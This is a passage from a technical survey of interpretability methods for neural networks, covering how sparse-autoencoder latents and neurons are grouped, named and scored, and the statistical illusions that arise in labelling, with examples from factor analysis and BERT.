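The automatic groups are clearly better than random ones, and on the text test they are about as good as the human groups. Their lead over the human groups on the latent test is weaker evidence, because that test uses the same kind of descriptions from which the language model built its groups, while people could group latents for reasons the descriptions leave out. The wrong options also came from latents left ungrouped. The human annotators grouped only about 34 latents per graph, so some of the leftovers may have fitted their groups quite well. The automatic method considered every latent and set aside those that did not fit, which makes its wrong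 options easier to reject. With two other language models as judges, the ordering was mostly similar, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 the human groups were slightly ahead on the text test, 72.0% to 70.9%.

In a second experiment, the expected concept was known in advance. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first recall Texas and then its capital. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 such prompts, half about US states and half about other countries, and checked whether the method produced a group for the unnamed state or country. It did in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the relevant latents were in the graph but the method did not group them, and in the third they were missing from the graph. Amplifying the groups made the right answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely. The result is impressive for so simple a method, but the language model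 that did the grouping had access to both the question and the predicted answer, and Texas is easy to guess from "Dallas" and "Austin".

Arithmetic was harder. Earlier work had found that language models add by two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 additions and had a language model sort the names of the 1,885 resulting groups. About 65% of the names described something on the surface, such as a digit or a plus sign, and 29% amounted to "say a number". Only 12 described a step in the arithmetic. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the latent test and 70% on the text test. A group of latents for the digit 4 is coherent and easy to recognise from its description, but it doesn't explain how the model adds.

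Patel and colleagues point out that the method does not use each latent's layer and position or the connections between latents. It therefore depends entirely on what is in the descriptions. A latent that helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9 may be described as responding to digits, and regrouping cannot then recover its role.

Patel and colleagues also repeated the capitals experiment with the model's own neurons. The method grouped only 22% of these, compared with 60% of the transcoder latents, and on one prompt it found a Vermont group among the latents but not among the neurons. The researchers suggest that many neurons lack a clear concept, which seems to conflict with the recent evidence that most neurons have one main function. But they gave the method about 148 neurons per graph and only 45 latents, so the neurons included more units with little influence, and a neuron can have a clear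 function that is irrelevant to the prompt. The method grouped slightly more neurons than latents per graph, 32 against 27.

### Granularity and the concepts an analyst finds

Each of these methods has a setting for how finely it divides the latents, and that setting partly determines which concepts appear. In ADAG, the setting is the number of groups. Arora and colleagues used 64 groups for the whole set of capitals questions, and one group covered Dallas and Texas together. In an earlier manual analysis of the same question, researchers kept "Dallas" and "Texas" apart, and their graph mainly showed the step from city to state. In the automatic version, this step happens inside a single node, so someone who saw only that graph could reasonably conclude that the model goes straight from the city to the capital.

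On a question about Dallas, neurons for the city and neurons for the state both depend on the word "Dallas" and both help to produce "Austin". Using more groups might separate them, but their profiles may be too alike for that. Adding a question about Houston would not directly lower their similarity, because similarity is averaged only over prompts on which both neurons appear.

For addition, Arora and colleagues used 256 groups and all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. On $18 + 24$ they found one group for sums near 42, which was active when the total was around 40 or 140, and another for even sums. These are much closer to steps in a calculation than Patel and colleagues' digit groups. The number of groups can't explain the whole difference, because the two teams studied different models and units, and profiles computed over thousands of sums contain information that short descriptions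 lack. Switching off or doubling any one group on this sum never changed the model's top answer, so no single group was essential to that answer.

Patel and colleagues set the granularity through written instructions to the language model. It is to keep a distinction if it helps explain the prompt and the predicted output, and to merge groups that play the same role in that explanation. For the Dallas prompt, several neighbouring states may become one group while Texas keeps its own. This makes the graph easy to read, but the boundaries then depend partly on the expected explanation. A mechanism that treated Texas and Oklahoma alike would be hard to see in such a graph.

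People and the automatic method also divided the same graphs differently. On a French prompt whose answer is "summer", the automatic method produced a "say summer" group, while the human annotators had a broader group for seasons and times of year. On the analogy "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", the automatic method separated countries, nationalities and languages, which the annotators had largely combined. Although both groupings for the French prompt describe the same latents, the automatic one suggests that the model has already selected "summer", while the human one suggests only that it is representing seasons.

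The usual scores do not show which division is better. In the comparison with human annotators, groups of about five latents and groups of about 26 did almost equally well on the text test. When the concepts are annotated, the vocabulary determines how fine the groups are, as it did for the orange birds, and a finer or coarser list of attributes would have produced different groups from the same SAE. An analyst can at least repeat the grouping at several settings and see which groups persist. If "Texas" appears as a separate step with 100 groups but not with 64, the report should give both results, because a reader who sees only one will assume that the number of steps is a property of the model.

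## How names are given to dimensions and groups

After choosing and grouping the latents, analysts name them in three main ways. A person can read the examples that activate a latent most, a program can look up the nearest entry in a fixed vocabulary, or a language model can write a description for another model to score. The methods use different evidence, so they can give the same latent three different names even when each is applied correctly.

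### Reading the strongest examples

The analyst runs the model over a large collection of texts or images, sorts them by the latent's activation and looks at the top ten or twenty, usually with the most active words highlighted. The analyst then names the latent with a short phrase for what these examples have in common.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) had one team member and a language model label six latents from the same highlighted texts. For one latent, the person wrote "time measurements" and the model wrote "units of time". For a more varied latent, both labels mentioned US presidents and special occasions, but the person also included "separation" and "encryption", while the model included "recollection" and "personal experiences". The person's labels were shorter and often left out the context. One reader and six latents are too few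 to show how often two people would agree.

The texts that activate a latent most strongly can also be a poor sample of what it responds to. EleutherAI, a research group that published a labelling tool in 2024, discusses a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If its top ten texts all contain "don't", a reader will leave "won't" out of the label and have no reason to suspect a mistake. Sometimes the top examples have nothing visible in common. One latent near the end of a small model was active mostly on function words and punctuation. A language model found no pattern in the examples, and a person reading only those inputs probably wouldn't have either. The language model found a pattern when it also received the words that the latent promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself".

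### Looking up the nearest word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, named the latents of a vision SAE without anybody looking at images. Their SAE reconstructs image features from CLIP, a model whose image encoder and text encoder learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The SAE's decoder directions therefore lie in a space that also contains words. Rao and colleagues took the 20,000 most frequent English words as their vocabulary $V$ and passed each word $v$ through the text encoder $T$. A latent $c$ with decoder direction $p_c$ then gets the name

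$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in V}\ \cos\left(p_c, T(v)\right)$$

which is the word whose vector points most nearly the same way. Earlier methods had matched words to single neurons. The lookup is cheap and gives the same answer every time, but it returns a word even if none of them fits.

Rao and colleagues changed the vocabulary to see what happens when the right word is missing. Two latents both had the name "bridge". When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each latent got one of these more specific names. When they instead removed "bridge" from the original list, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge respectively. Someone who saw only "prague" would wrongly conclude that the model recognises a city. Two latents named "tree" became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" with the longer list,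 and "ornaments" and "branches" with the shorter one.

A low cosine can mean that a latent has no clear concept. In a user study, people found the top images of poorly aligned latents less consistent. But the cosine can also be low because the vocabulary lacks the right word, and the cosine alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Some latents in the study had consistent images but an inaccurate name.

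The lookup also ignores when the latent is active, so two latents with the same decoder direction get the same name even if they are never active together.

### Writing a description and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do the reading and then checked its descriptions with a second use of GPT-4. They worked on individual neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

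1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Give these texts, with the activation on each token, to the *explainer*, which writes a short description.
3. Give only the description and some evaluation texts to the *simulator*, which predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

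$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2\ \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

This correlation is the *simulation score*. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, that the vast majority scored poorly, and that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. The average score in one layer was 0.147, even though the test texts included each neuron's strongest examples. The team then searched that layer for directions that were easy to describe, adjusting each one to raise its score, and the average rose to 0.718. A high score is therefore much easier to get when the analyst can change the unit to suit the description.

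*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to SAE latents with a different test. Because an SAE latent is inactive on almost all text, the test measures how well a description distinguishes texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. In *detection scoring*, the scorer uses the description to predict which excerpts in a mixed set activate the latent, and the score is the share it classifies correctly. *Fuzzing* is a similar test for individual tokens, in which some words in the excerpts are marked and the scorer judges whether the marks match where the latent activates.

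The "stop" latent shows how simulation and detection differ. In four two-token texts, it has an activation of 8 on the second token of "don't stop" and 4 on the second token of "won't stop", and is inactive on "bus stop" and "please wait". We assume the language model follows each description literally, predicting the same positive activation wherever the description applies and zero elsewhere. The last two columns repeat the test with "good morning" in place of "bus stop".

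| Description | Simulation | Detection | Simulation, no "bus stop" | Detection, no "bus stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.70 | 75% | 0.93 | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.88 | 75% | 0.88 | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0.93 | 100% | 0.93 | 100% |

The broad and narrow descriptions tie on detection because each gets one text wrong. The narrow one scores higher on simulation because it predicts the strongest activation and raises no false alarm. Without the "bus stop" text, the broad description does as well as the correct one on both scores. Random texts rarely contain the word "stop", so using them as negatives seldom reveals that a description is too broad. EleutherAI suggests taking negatives from texts that activate latents with similar decoder directions, because those texts are more likely to be near misses.

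Detection is also much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 latents at $588 for detection and $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation, depending on the variant. People's ratings of 81 descriptions correlated most strongly with the fuzzing scores, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

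Typical detection scores are respectable but not high. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports medians of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its descriptions are faithful. Whether they are accurate enough depends on their use. Paulo and colleagues test on equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts, although fewer than one relevant excerpt in 10,000 activates a given latent. If a description is right 75% of the time on both kinds, and 100 of a million excerpts activate the latent, someone using the description would correctly identify 75 of the 100 but also wrongly select about 250,000 others. The description may still give a reader a fair idea of the latent, but it would be useless for finding activations in ordinary text.

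The scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents in each of two language models under varying conditions. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents. When they only reworded the descriptions, this share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection scores in the two models. When they drew a new random set of activating examples, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and to about zero for simulation. The ten latents with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw were hardly more likely than chance to be in the top ten on another. Average scores barely changed, so a paper that reports only averages would not show this instability.

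van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone, because it reached only 0.24 and 0.27 when the wording changed. This is awkward, since fuzzing agreed best with people in the earlier study. The two results are compatible, because a score can follow human judgement on average across many descriptions and still be too noisy to rank individual latents.

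Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test a description against the inputs that activate a latent. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs, and its detection score was 0.6. They proposed *intervention scoring* for such cases. The scorer reads text generated with the latent altered, and the score measures how much more probable the description is given this text than given unaltered text. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a latent with a poor detection score sometimes just needs a description of its effect on the output.

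### How the labelling set-up changes the result

Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range of activations did better on average but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested such choices on synthetic faces, microscope slides of tissue (histopathology) and satellite images (remote sensing). GPT-4.1 named each latent from images that activated it and images that did not, then used the name to classify other images. The table gives the F1 score of this classification in percent, where guessing scores about 50. Scores are comparable only within each group of rows, because other settings changed between groups.

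| Setting | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Layout:* images combined into two grids | 59.9 | 67.9 | 69.4 |
| *Layout:* each image separate | 56.1 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| *Positives:* above the 50th percentile of activation | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| *Positives:* above the 90th percentile | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| *Negatives:* none | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| *Negatives:* random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
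| *Negatives:* generated counterparts | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

More examples helped on all three datasets, but no setting of the other choices was best on all of them. Meissen and colleagues attribute the differences to the kind of concept. A generator can remove the glasses from a face without changing the rest, which gives a clean comparison, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. The images that activated a latent most strongly were reliable examples for the synthetic faces but were often odd in the real datasets. A latent for pale staining, for example, may be most active on an empty slide. The results also depend on the labelling model. When Qwen3-VL named the face latents instead of GPT-4.1, random negatives beat the generated ones.

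The team also labelled face attributes whose true names they knew. The generated labels scored 85.2 or 87.5, depending on the negatives, and the true names scored 88.2. So the procedure works well when a direction closely matches a nameable attribute. The much lower scores in the table may be partly due to latents that no short phrase describes.

### Naming a group

When several latents form one unit, the analyst can pool their evidence and describe the pool, or describe each member and summarise the descriptions.

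ADAG, the system from Arora and colleagues that groups neurons by what drives them and what they promote, pools the evidence. For a group $G$ and a prompt $x$, it averages the members' input attributions and, separately, their output contributions:

$$\bar a(G, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{f \in G} a(f, x), \qquad \bar c(G, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{f \in G} c(f, x)$$

An explainer describes each average, and a scorer tests the descriptions by simulation. Averaging across a group's members gives more weight to those with larger effects, but it can hide a response that only a few members have. If one neuron in a group of ten responds to "Houston" and the others do nothing on that prompt, the average there is a tenth of that neuron's value. It may then fall below the threshold at which ADAG highlights a word for the explainer, in which case the description will not mention Houston.

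Bills and colleagues named clusters of neurons using descriptions of the individual neurons. According to their account, quoted in Willison's blog entry *9th May 2023* (2023), they turned each neuron's description into a vector, clustered the vectors and asked GPT-4 to label each cluster. Kopf and colleagues did much the same with descriptions from GPT-2 XL and got 50 clusters with labels such as "Legal and Administrative Affairs" and "Events and Activities". Houston would at least appear once in a list of ten descriptions. But the list doesn't show how strongly each member responds, and anything the separate descriptions omit is lost. Summaries of summaries also tend to become vague, as with "Events and Activities", which could cover a large part of English text.

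ADAG also loses some detail this way, because another language model condenses the input and output descriptions into one short label. A reader cannot tell from the label "Dallas Texas" whether the group responds to Dallas, promotes Texas or both.

Arora and colleagues compared human and automatic descriptions of eight groups that researchers had made by hand for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One expert and the language models described the same evidence, and a language model scored both sets of descriptions by simulation. For input descriptions, the mean score was 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the models. For output descriptions, it was 0.648 for the expert and 0.812 for the models. The table shows the models' score minus the expert's for each group.

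| Group | Models' lead on outputs | Models' lead on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| state | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| say a capital | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| say a location | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| location | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Texas | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| capital | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| say Austin | 0.00 | −0.23 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the models are about as good as the expert on inputs and vastly better on outputs. However, the model's score is the best of 20 attempts, while the expert gave only one description. If the attempts varied normally with a standard deviation of 0.05, picking the best of 20 would add about 0.09 to the score on average. That would account for over half of the lead on outputs and would put a typical attempt on inputs clearly behind the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 also both wrote and scored the output descriptions, so its wording may have suited the scorer. The comparison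 shows that generating many candidates and keeping the best is a practical way to get high-scoring descriptions, but it is weaker evidence that a model understands the groups better than an expert does.

Pooled evidence also covers only the prompts in the pool. Arora and colleagues applied ADAG to about 150 versions of a message that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about taking pills. The explainer labelled one group "urgent medication reminders". Switching that group off cut the rate of harmful answers from 28% to zero, but the researchers think the group handles instruction-following in general. Every prompt was about pills, so the explainer had no evidence for a broader label.

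### Latents with no single good name

If a latent is active on several unrelated things, any single label for it will be incomplete or vague. PRISM, a method from Kopf and colleagues, allows several descriptions per latent. It collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a latent's activations, groups them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model describe each cluster from the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations. It then measures how similar the five descriptions are. Low similarity suggests that the latent responds to several concepts.

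OpenAI's earlier work had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The neuron may have several functions, but the variety could also be an effect of the clustering. If a neuron responds to the word "a", sorting its excerpts into five clusters by subject will still produce five subjects, and a language model may describe those instead of the word. Fixing the number of clusters at five also means that a latent with one concept gets five nearly identical labels, while eight concepts in one latent have to be combined into five.

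To score a description, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write texts that fit it. They then compute the probability that such a text activates the latent more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance. They report both the best and the average of the five descriptions:

| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average | Earlier single-description method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
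| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Choosing the best of five descriptions raises the score, as choosing the best of 20 does in ADAG. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the average score was 0.52, but the best of five still scored 0.65. PRISM's 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65, and it is still clearly higher. For SAE latents, PRISM's best description scored no higher than the single description from the earlier method.

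Kopf and colleagues take these results as evidence that neurons are easier to describe than SAE latents, while Paulo and colleagues found the opposite with detection and fuzzing. The disagreement might arise because Paulo and colleagues used real text that activates the latent, whereas PRISM's score depends on newly written text. EleutherAI found that texts written to match a description often fail to activate the latent, perhaps because the description omits necessary context. This would lower the scores of narrow SAE latents more than those of broad neurons.

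### Naming only part of the dictionary

The analyst can also leave difficult latents unnamed. *ConceptScope* starts with 32,768 latents of an SAE trained on CLIP and applies two filters before naming any. It drops latents whose activation does not exceed 0.5 on any ImageNet training image, because weaker activations did not show clear concepts. It also drops those whose average activation over all the images exceeds 0.1, because latents that are active so often are hard to interpret. This leaves the 3,103 latents mentioned earlier, or 9.5%. GPT-4o names each latent in two or three words from the five images that activate it most strongly, for about $7 in total.

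As a check, a second model named the same latents, and the two sets of names had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 or 0.86, depending on the text encoder. These scores are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because even "textured" and "knitted fringe" score 0.81 on the encoder that gave the higher average. Both models also saw the same five images for each latent, so their agreement is little evidence that a name fits the latent's other activations.

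*ConceptScope* aims to find biases in image collections, such as the fact that about three quarters of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle images were taken on beaches. Filtering is reasonable for this purpose, which requires usable concepts but not a full description of CLIP. Claims about CLIP itself also have to consider the latents that were filtered out. If 90% of the names were accurate, they would cover 90% of the latents that remain after filtering but only 8.5% of the dictionary. The number of latents may also understate what is missing, since every latent dropped by the second filter has a higher average activation than any that remains. The unnamed latents could therefore account for much of the SAE's reconstruction.

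Even without a deliberate filter, latents can go unnamed because they rarely or never activate. In one large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of the latents were active no more than 200 times in ten million tokens, and 15% were never active. On text closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 15% and 1%, so some of the inactive latents do activate on suitable input.

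A partial list of names can support a claim that CLIP represents a concept, but not a claim that it doesn't. If the name "railroad tracks" passes testing, CLIP's activations contain information about railroad tracks, regardless of what the other latents represent. If no name mentions wheelchairs, CLIP may still represent them in one or more of the 29,665 unnamed latents.

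## When the label comes from the analyst

A label can read well, score respectably and win general agreement, yet still be wrong because the analyst supplied the concept. How much a label tells us about a latent depends on what the analyst would have written for a different one. If someone can find a good name for any dimension, even one that contains only noise, the fact that they found a name is no evidence of meaning. In terms of odds,

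$$\frac{P(\text{meaningful} \mid \text{named})}{P(\text{noise} \mid \text{named})} = \frac{P(\text{named} \mid \text{meaningful})}{P(\text{named} \mid \text{noise})} \times \frac{P(\text{meaningful})}{P(\text{noise})}$$

For such a person the first fraction on the right is 1, so the name leaves the odds unchanged.

The analyst's own concepts can enter a label in several ways. The list of available concepts limits the choice of label, and in one case a bridge latent was labelled "prague" because the vocabulary lacked "bridge". If every prompt in the dataset is about pills, a group of neurons that handles instructions may be labelled "urgent medication reminders". Similarly, ten excerpts that all contain "don't stop" won't show that a latent also responds to "won't stop". The number of factors or groups determines whether Dallas and Texas appear as one concept or two. Expectations also affect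 labels, since a language model that has read a question about the state containing Dallas will readily label a group of latents "Texas". Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, a new dataset doesn't help if the analyst still expects Texas.

### Good names for bad factors

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, tried factor analysis on a problem with a known answer. A fictional operations researcher, Tom Swift, has to find a short classification scheme for 63 solid metal boxes. Armstrong drew each box's thickness and width at random from the whole numbers 1 to 4 and its length from 1 to 6, with thickness never greater than width and width never greater than length. There were seven boxes of each of nine metals, including aluminium, lead and gold. Swift's staff took 11 measurements of every box. Five of these (thickness, width, length,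 density and cost per pound) determine the other six, so a successful analysis should find those five.

Swift used principal components analysis, a relative of factor analysis that summarises all the variance in the measurements, including variance they do not share. He kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means that it accounts for more variance than a single measurement does. He then rotated the components, keeping them uncorrelated, and interpreted loadings above 0.70. Three components accounted for 90.7% of the variance:

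| Swift's name | Measurements with high loadings |
|---|---|
| Compactness | thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, edge length |
| Intensity | density, cost per pound |
| Shortness | length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area |

With four components, Swift's names became thickness, intensity, length and width. When he added nine physical properties, such as hardness and melting point, the analysis gave five components, which he called impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

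The name "shortness" depends on an arbitrary sign. Length loads −0.95 on that component, so a high value means a short box, but reversing the sign of the component and all its loadings would leave the fit unchanged. In the four-component solution, the component on which length loads −0.99 is named "length". Swift might also conclude that volume and surface area measure the same thing, because they correlate at 0.969. That is nearly true of these boxes, but a thin sheet can have the same surface area as a cube and far less volume.

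Swift had trouble naming his components, which might have warned him. Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the interpretation of factor analysis*, presented their data as the ratings that 50 employees had given their supervisors on 20 traits. The same kind of analysis produced nine factors that accounted for 71% of the variance. Unlike Swift, Armstrong and Soelberg found the factors rather easy to name, and they could easily think of published studies that supported them. "Social leadership" had high loadings on warm, active, enthusiastic and ambitious. "Docility" had high loadings on patient and shallow and a negative loading on aggressive. "Fascism" combined responsible with negative loadings on sensitive and democratic.

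The employees were fictional, and their ratings were random numbers from a table published by the RAND Corporation. Armstrong and Soelberg had assigned the trait names before they ran the analysis, which they ran only once. Random columns of numbers are uncorrelated only on average. Twenty traits form 190 pairs, and with 50 rows, about ten of these pairs will have a correlation above 0.28 or below -0.28 by chance. The analysis groups these chance correlations into factors. With unlimited data, nine factors from twenty uncorrelated traits would explain only 45% of the variance, so much of the apparent success came from the small sample.

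The demonstration has some weaknesses. Three of the nine factors ("sincerity", "kindness" and "tactfulness") had a high loading on only one trait, so naming them required no interpretation. Armstrong and Soelberg also knew that the data were random, and they did not test whether someone who thought the employees were real would have chosen similar names. Still, a journal reader who saw only the loadings and the name "social leadership" could not have known that the factor was noise.

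Armstrong and Soelberg examined 46 factor-analytic papers from six journals. Thirty reported no measure of reliability, such as whether the same factors reappear in another part of the data, 27 reported no measure of validity, and 21 reported neither. Armstrong and Soelberg gave credit for any attempt, successful or not, which favours the papers, but they left out studies that replicated earlier factors, which were the most likely to have checked. Several of the papers had results that looked no more impressive than those from random numbers, though the survey does not show that the unchecked factors were wrong.

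### What better methods repair

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, reply to the 1967 paper that its bad results came from bad choices, which they say were still common in psychology. They find six faults:

- Principal components analysis does not separate shared variance from variance peculiar to one measurement.
- The eigenvalue rule is a poor guide to the number of factors.
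- The rotation kept the factors uncorrelated, although Armstrong's recipe produces correlated dimensions. In 10,000 simulated boxes, thickness and width correlated at 0.60.
- Swift ignored loadings below an arbitrary cut-off.
- He had too few measurements related to cost.
- He included products such as volume, which a linear model can't represent properly.

Armstrong's data were unavailable, so Preacher and MacCallum used a correlation matrix that Ledyard Tucker had generated by a similar method. Swift's methods gave almost the same results on this matrix as in the original paper. Preacher and MacCallum then fitted a proper factor model and allowed the factors to correlate. To choose the number of factors, they looked for the last large drop in the eigenvalues and compared the eigenvalues with those of random data. Both criteria indicated four factors, which were clearly thickness, width,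 length and a combination of density and cost per pound.

After this reply, Armstrong's example no longer shows that factor analysis fails to find known dimensions. But most of the improvement came from changing the number of factors. When Swift kept four components instead of three, while still using the methods that Preacher and MacCallum reject, the names were already thickness, intensity, length and width. Preacher and MacCallum also chose the number of factors partly by how easy the solution was to interpret. They tried a fifth factor but dropped it because it had only weak loadings and did not help interpretation. This is sensible, and such judgements seem hard to avoid altogether. But if an analyst chooses a solution because its factors are easy to name, the names can't count as independent support for it.

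Density and cost per pound remain merged even in the corrected analysis. Preacher and MacCallum treat them as two signs of one common factor, which is a fair description of these data. But the data cover only nine metals, and the densest, gold, is also the most expensive. Adding boxes of a light but costly metal such as beryllium could have separated the two. "Intensity" is therefore a plausible-sounding name for a pattern that comes from the choice of metals, and better statistics on the same boxes would not reveal this.

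The comparison with random data would probably have eliminated most or all of the nine factors in the employee example, since those data were random. But it only tests whether there is anything to name. "Compactness" would have passed because the boxes do vary in size, and Swift's mistake was in how he divided and described that variation.

### Naming in hindsight

People tend to find an outcome obvious once they know it, even if they could not have predicted it. Selke and Balke (2010), in *Extracting Features from Ratings*, argue that this hindsight bias affects the naming of dimensions. The paper concerns recommender systems, which represent each film by a few dozen numbers that help to predict users' ratings. Other researchers had inspected these numbers and given the dimensions labels such as "Legendary", "Typical for men" and "NOT Monty Python". Selke and Balke write that people can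 find a fitting label for almost any dimension if they have enough time, and they suspect that "NOT Monty Python" arose this way. The directions of the axes were also often arbitrary, because the axes could be rotated without changing the predicted ratings.

They recommend collecting descriptions of the films before anyone sees a dimension. For their own test they used genres from the film database IMDb, and trained classifiers to predict a film's genres from its coordinates. The data were almost ten million ratings of 8,938 films. Because most genres are rare, they measured accuracy relative to a rule that always gives the more common answer:

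$$\kappa = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{acc}_{\text{maj}}}{1 - \text{acc}_{\text{maj}}}$$

Here acc is the classifier's accuracy and acc with the subscript "maj" is the accuracy of that rule. About 10% of the films were horror, so always answering "not horror" is right about 90% of the time. The best classifier reached a κ of 0.56 for horror on the standard kind of factor model, which corresponds to an accuracy of nearly 96%. The κ was 0.05 for war films and 0.03 for fantasy, hardly better than never choosing the genre. The average over 13 genres was 0.25. An older method that places similarly rated films close together did almost as well, although Selke and Balke had expected it to do much worse.

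The coordinates therefore contain some information about genre, but less than the confident labels had suggested. The test uses all the coordinates at once, so it can't confirm or refute a label on any single dimension. It also replaces the analyst's free choice of words with a fixed list of genres. This prevents anyone from choosing labels to fit the dimensions after seeing them, but a dimension that really did separate quirky films from formulaic ones would contribute little to the result, because neither is a genre.

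A person or language model that labels a latent from its strongest examples is also naming it in hindsight. A stricter task would be to write the label before finding out which excerpts activate the latent. The scorer in detection scoring has roughly this task, but the explainer never does.

### The texts and pictures behind a label

The label an analyst gives a neuron can depend on which texts the analyst reads. An early language-model example comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021), which studied neurons in BERT that seemed to encode a single simple concept. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the study drew sentences from two question datasets (QQP and QNLI), Wikipedia and books. For each neuron, annotators read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most and looked for a shared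 property, such as length or similar wording. A neuron could appear to stand for one concept in one collection and an unrelated concept in another. The same happened with weighted combinations of neurons.

They trace the illusion to three sources. One is that each collection contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation rises with both legal wording and lists of dates. In a collection with many contracts and few dates, its top ten sentences will all be legal. In a collection of historical timelines, they will all contain dates. Each label fits the sentences the annotators read but leaves out part of what activates the neuron.

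Another source is that BERT represents similar sentences by nearby points. The ten sentences furthest along a direction will often be near each other, so even an arbitrary direction may have a coherent top ten. In the odds formula above, this raises the probability of finding a name for noise. The remaining source is annotator error, as people sometimes reported a pattern that was not there.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) accepts that the illusion is real and concludes that none of the concepts found in single datasets reflects what a neuron encodes. That may go too far, because a label from one dataset can be a correct partial description, as in the example of contracts and dates. The more recent estimate that about 90% of one model's neurons have a single main function seems to count against this conclusion, but it concerns a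 different model. Bolukbasi and colleagues also studied coordinates of BERT's final-layer embeddings, which need not behave like neurons inside the network. For SAE latents, van der Ben and colleagues found that drawing new activating examples largely changed which descriptions scored best, so a label from one collection of text needs checking on another before anyone treats it as general.

Experiments that change the model can mislead in a similar way. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note by a researcher who had encountered the problem twice, points out that these experiments usually compare averages over a chosen dataset. Suppose removing a latent raises the output by 1 on some prompts and lowers it by 1 on the others. If it raises the output on 60% of the prompts, the average effect is +0.2, and the analyst may say the latent suppresses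 the output. If it does so on only 40%, the average is −0.2, and the analyst may say the same latent in the same model promotes the output.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found labels that passed several checks but fitted less well than they seemed to. They compared people with VGG-16, an image-classification network, on the task of picking the odd one out of three pictures. The human data were 4.7 million published judgements about 1,854 objects. For the network, they took 24,102 pictures of the same objects and calculated which two in each set of three had the most similar activations. From these choices they derived 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

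Twelve people labelled the network's dimensions. For each one they looked at a grid of thirty pictures, ranging from the highest values down to the 32nd percentile, and wrote up to five labels. Many dimensions seemed easy to interpret, with labels to do with food, technology or roundness. Mahner and colleagues then checked the labels in three ways:

- They made heat maps of the image regions that drove each dimension.
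- They used an image generator to produce pictures with very high values on a dimension.
- They changed the colour, shape or background of pictures and measured the effect.

The results largely agreed with the labels. Many researchers would have stopped there.

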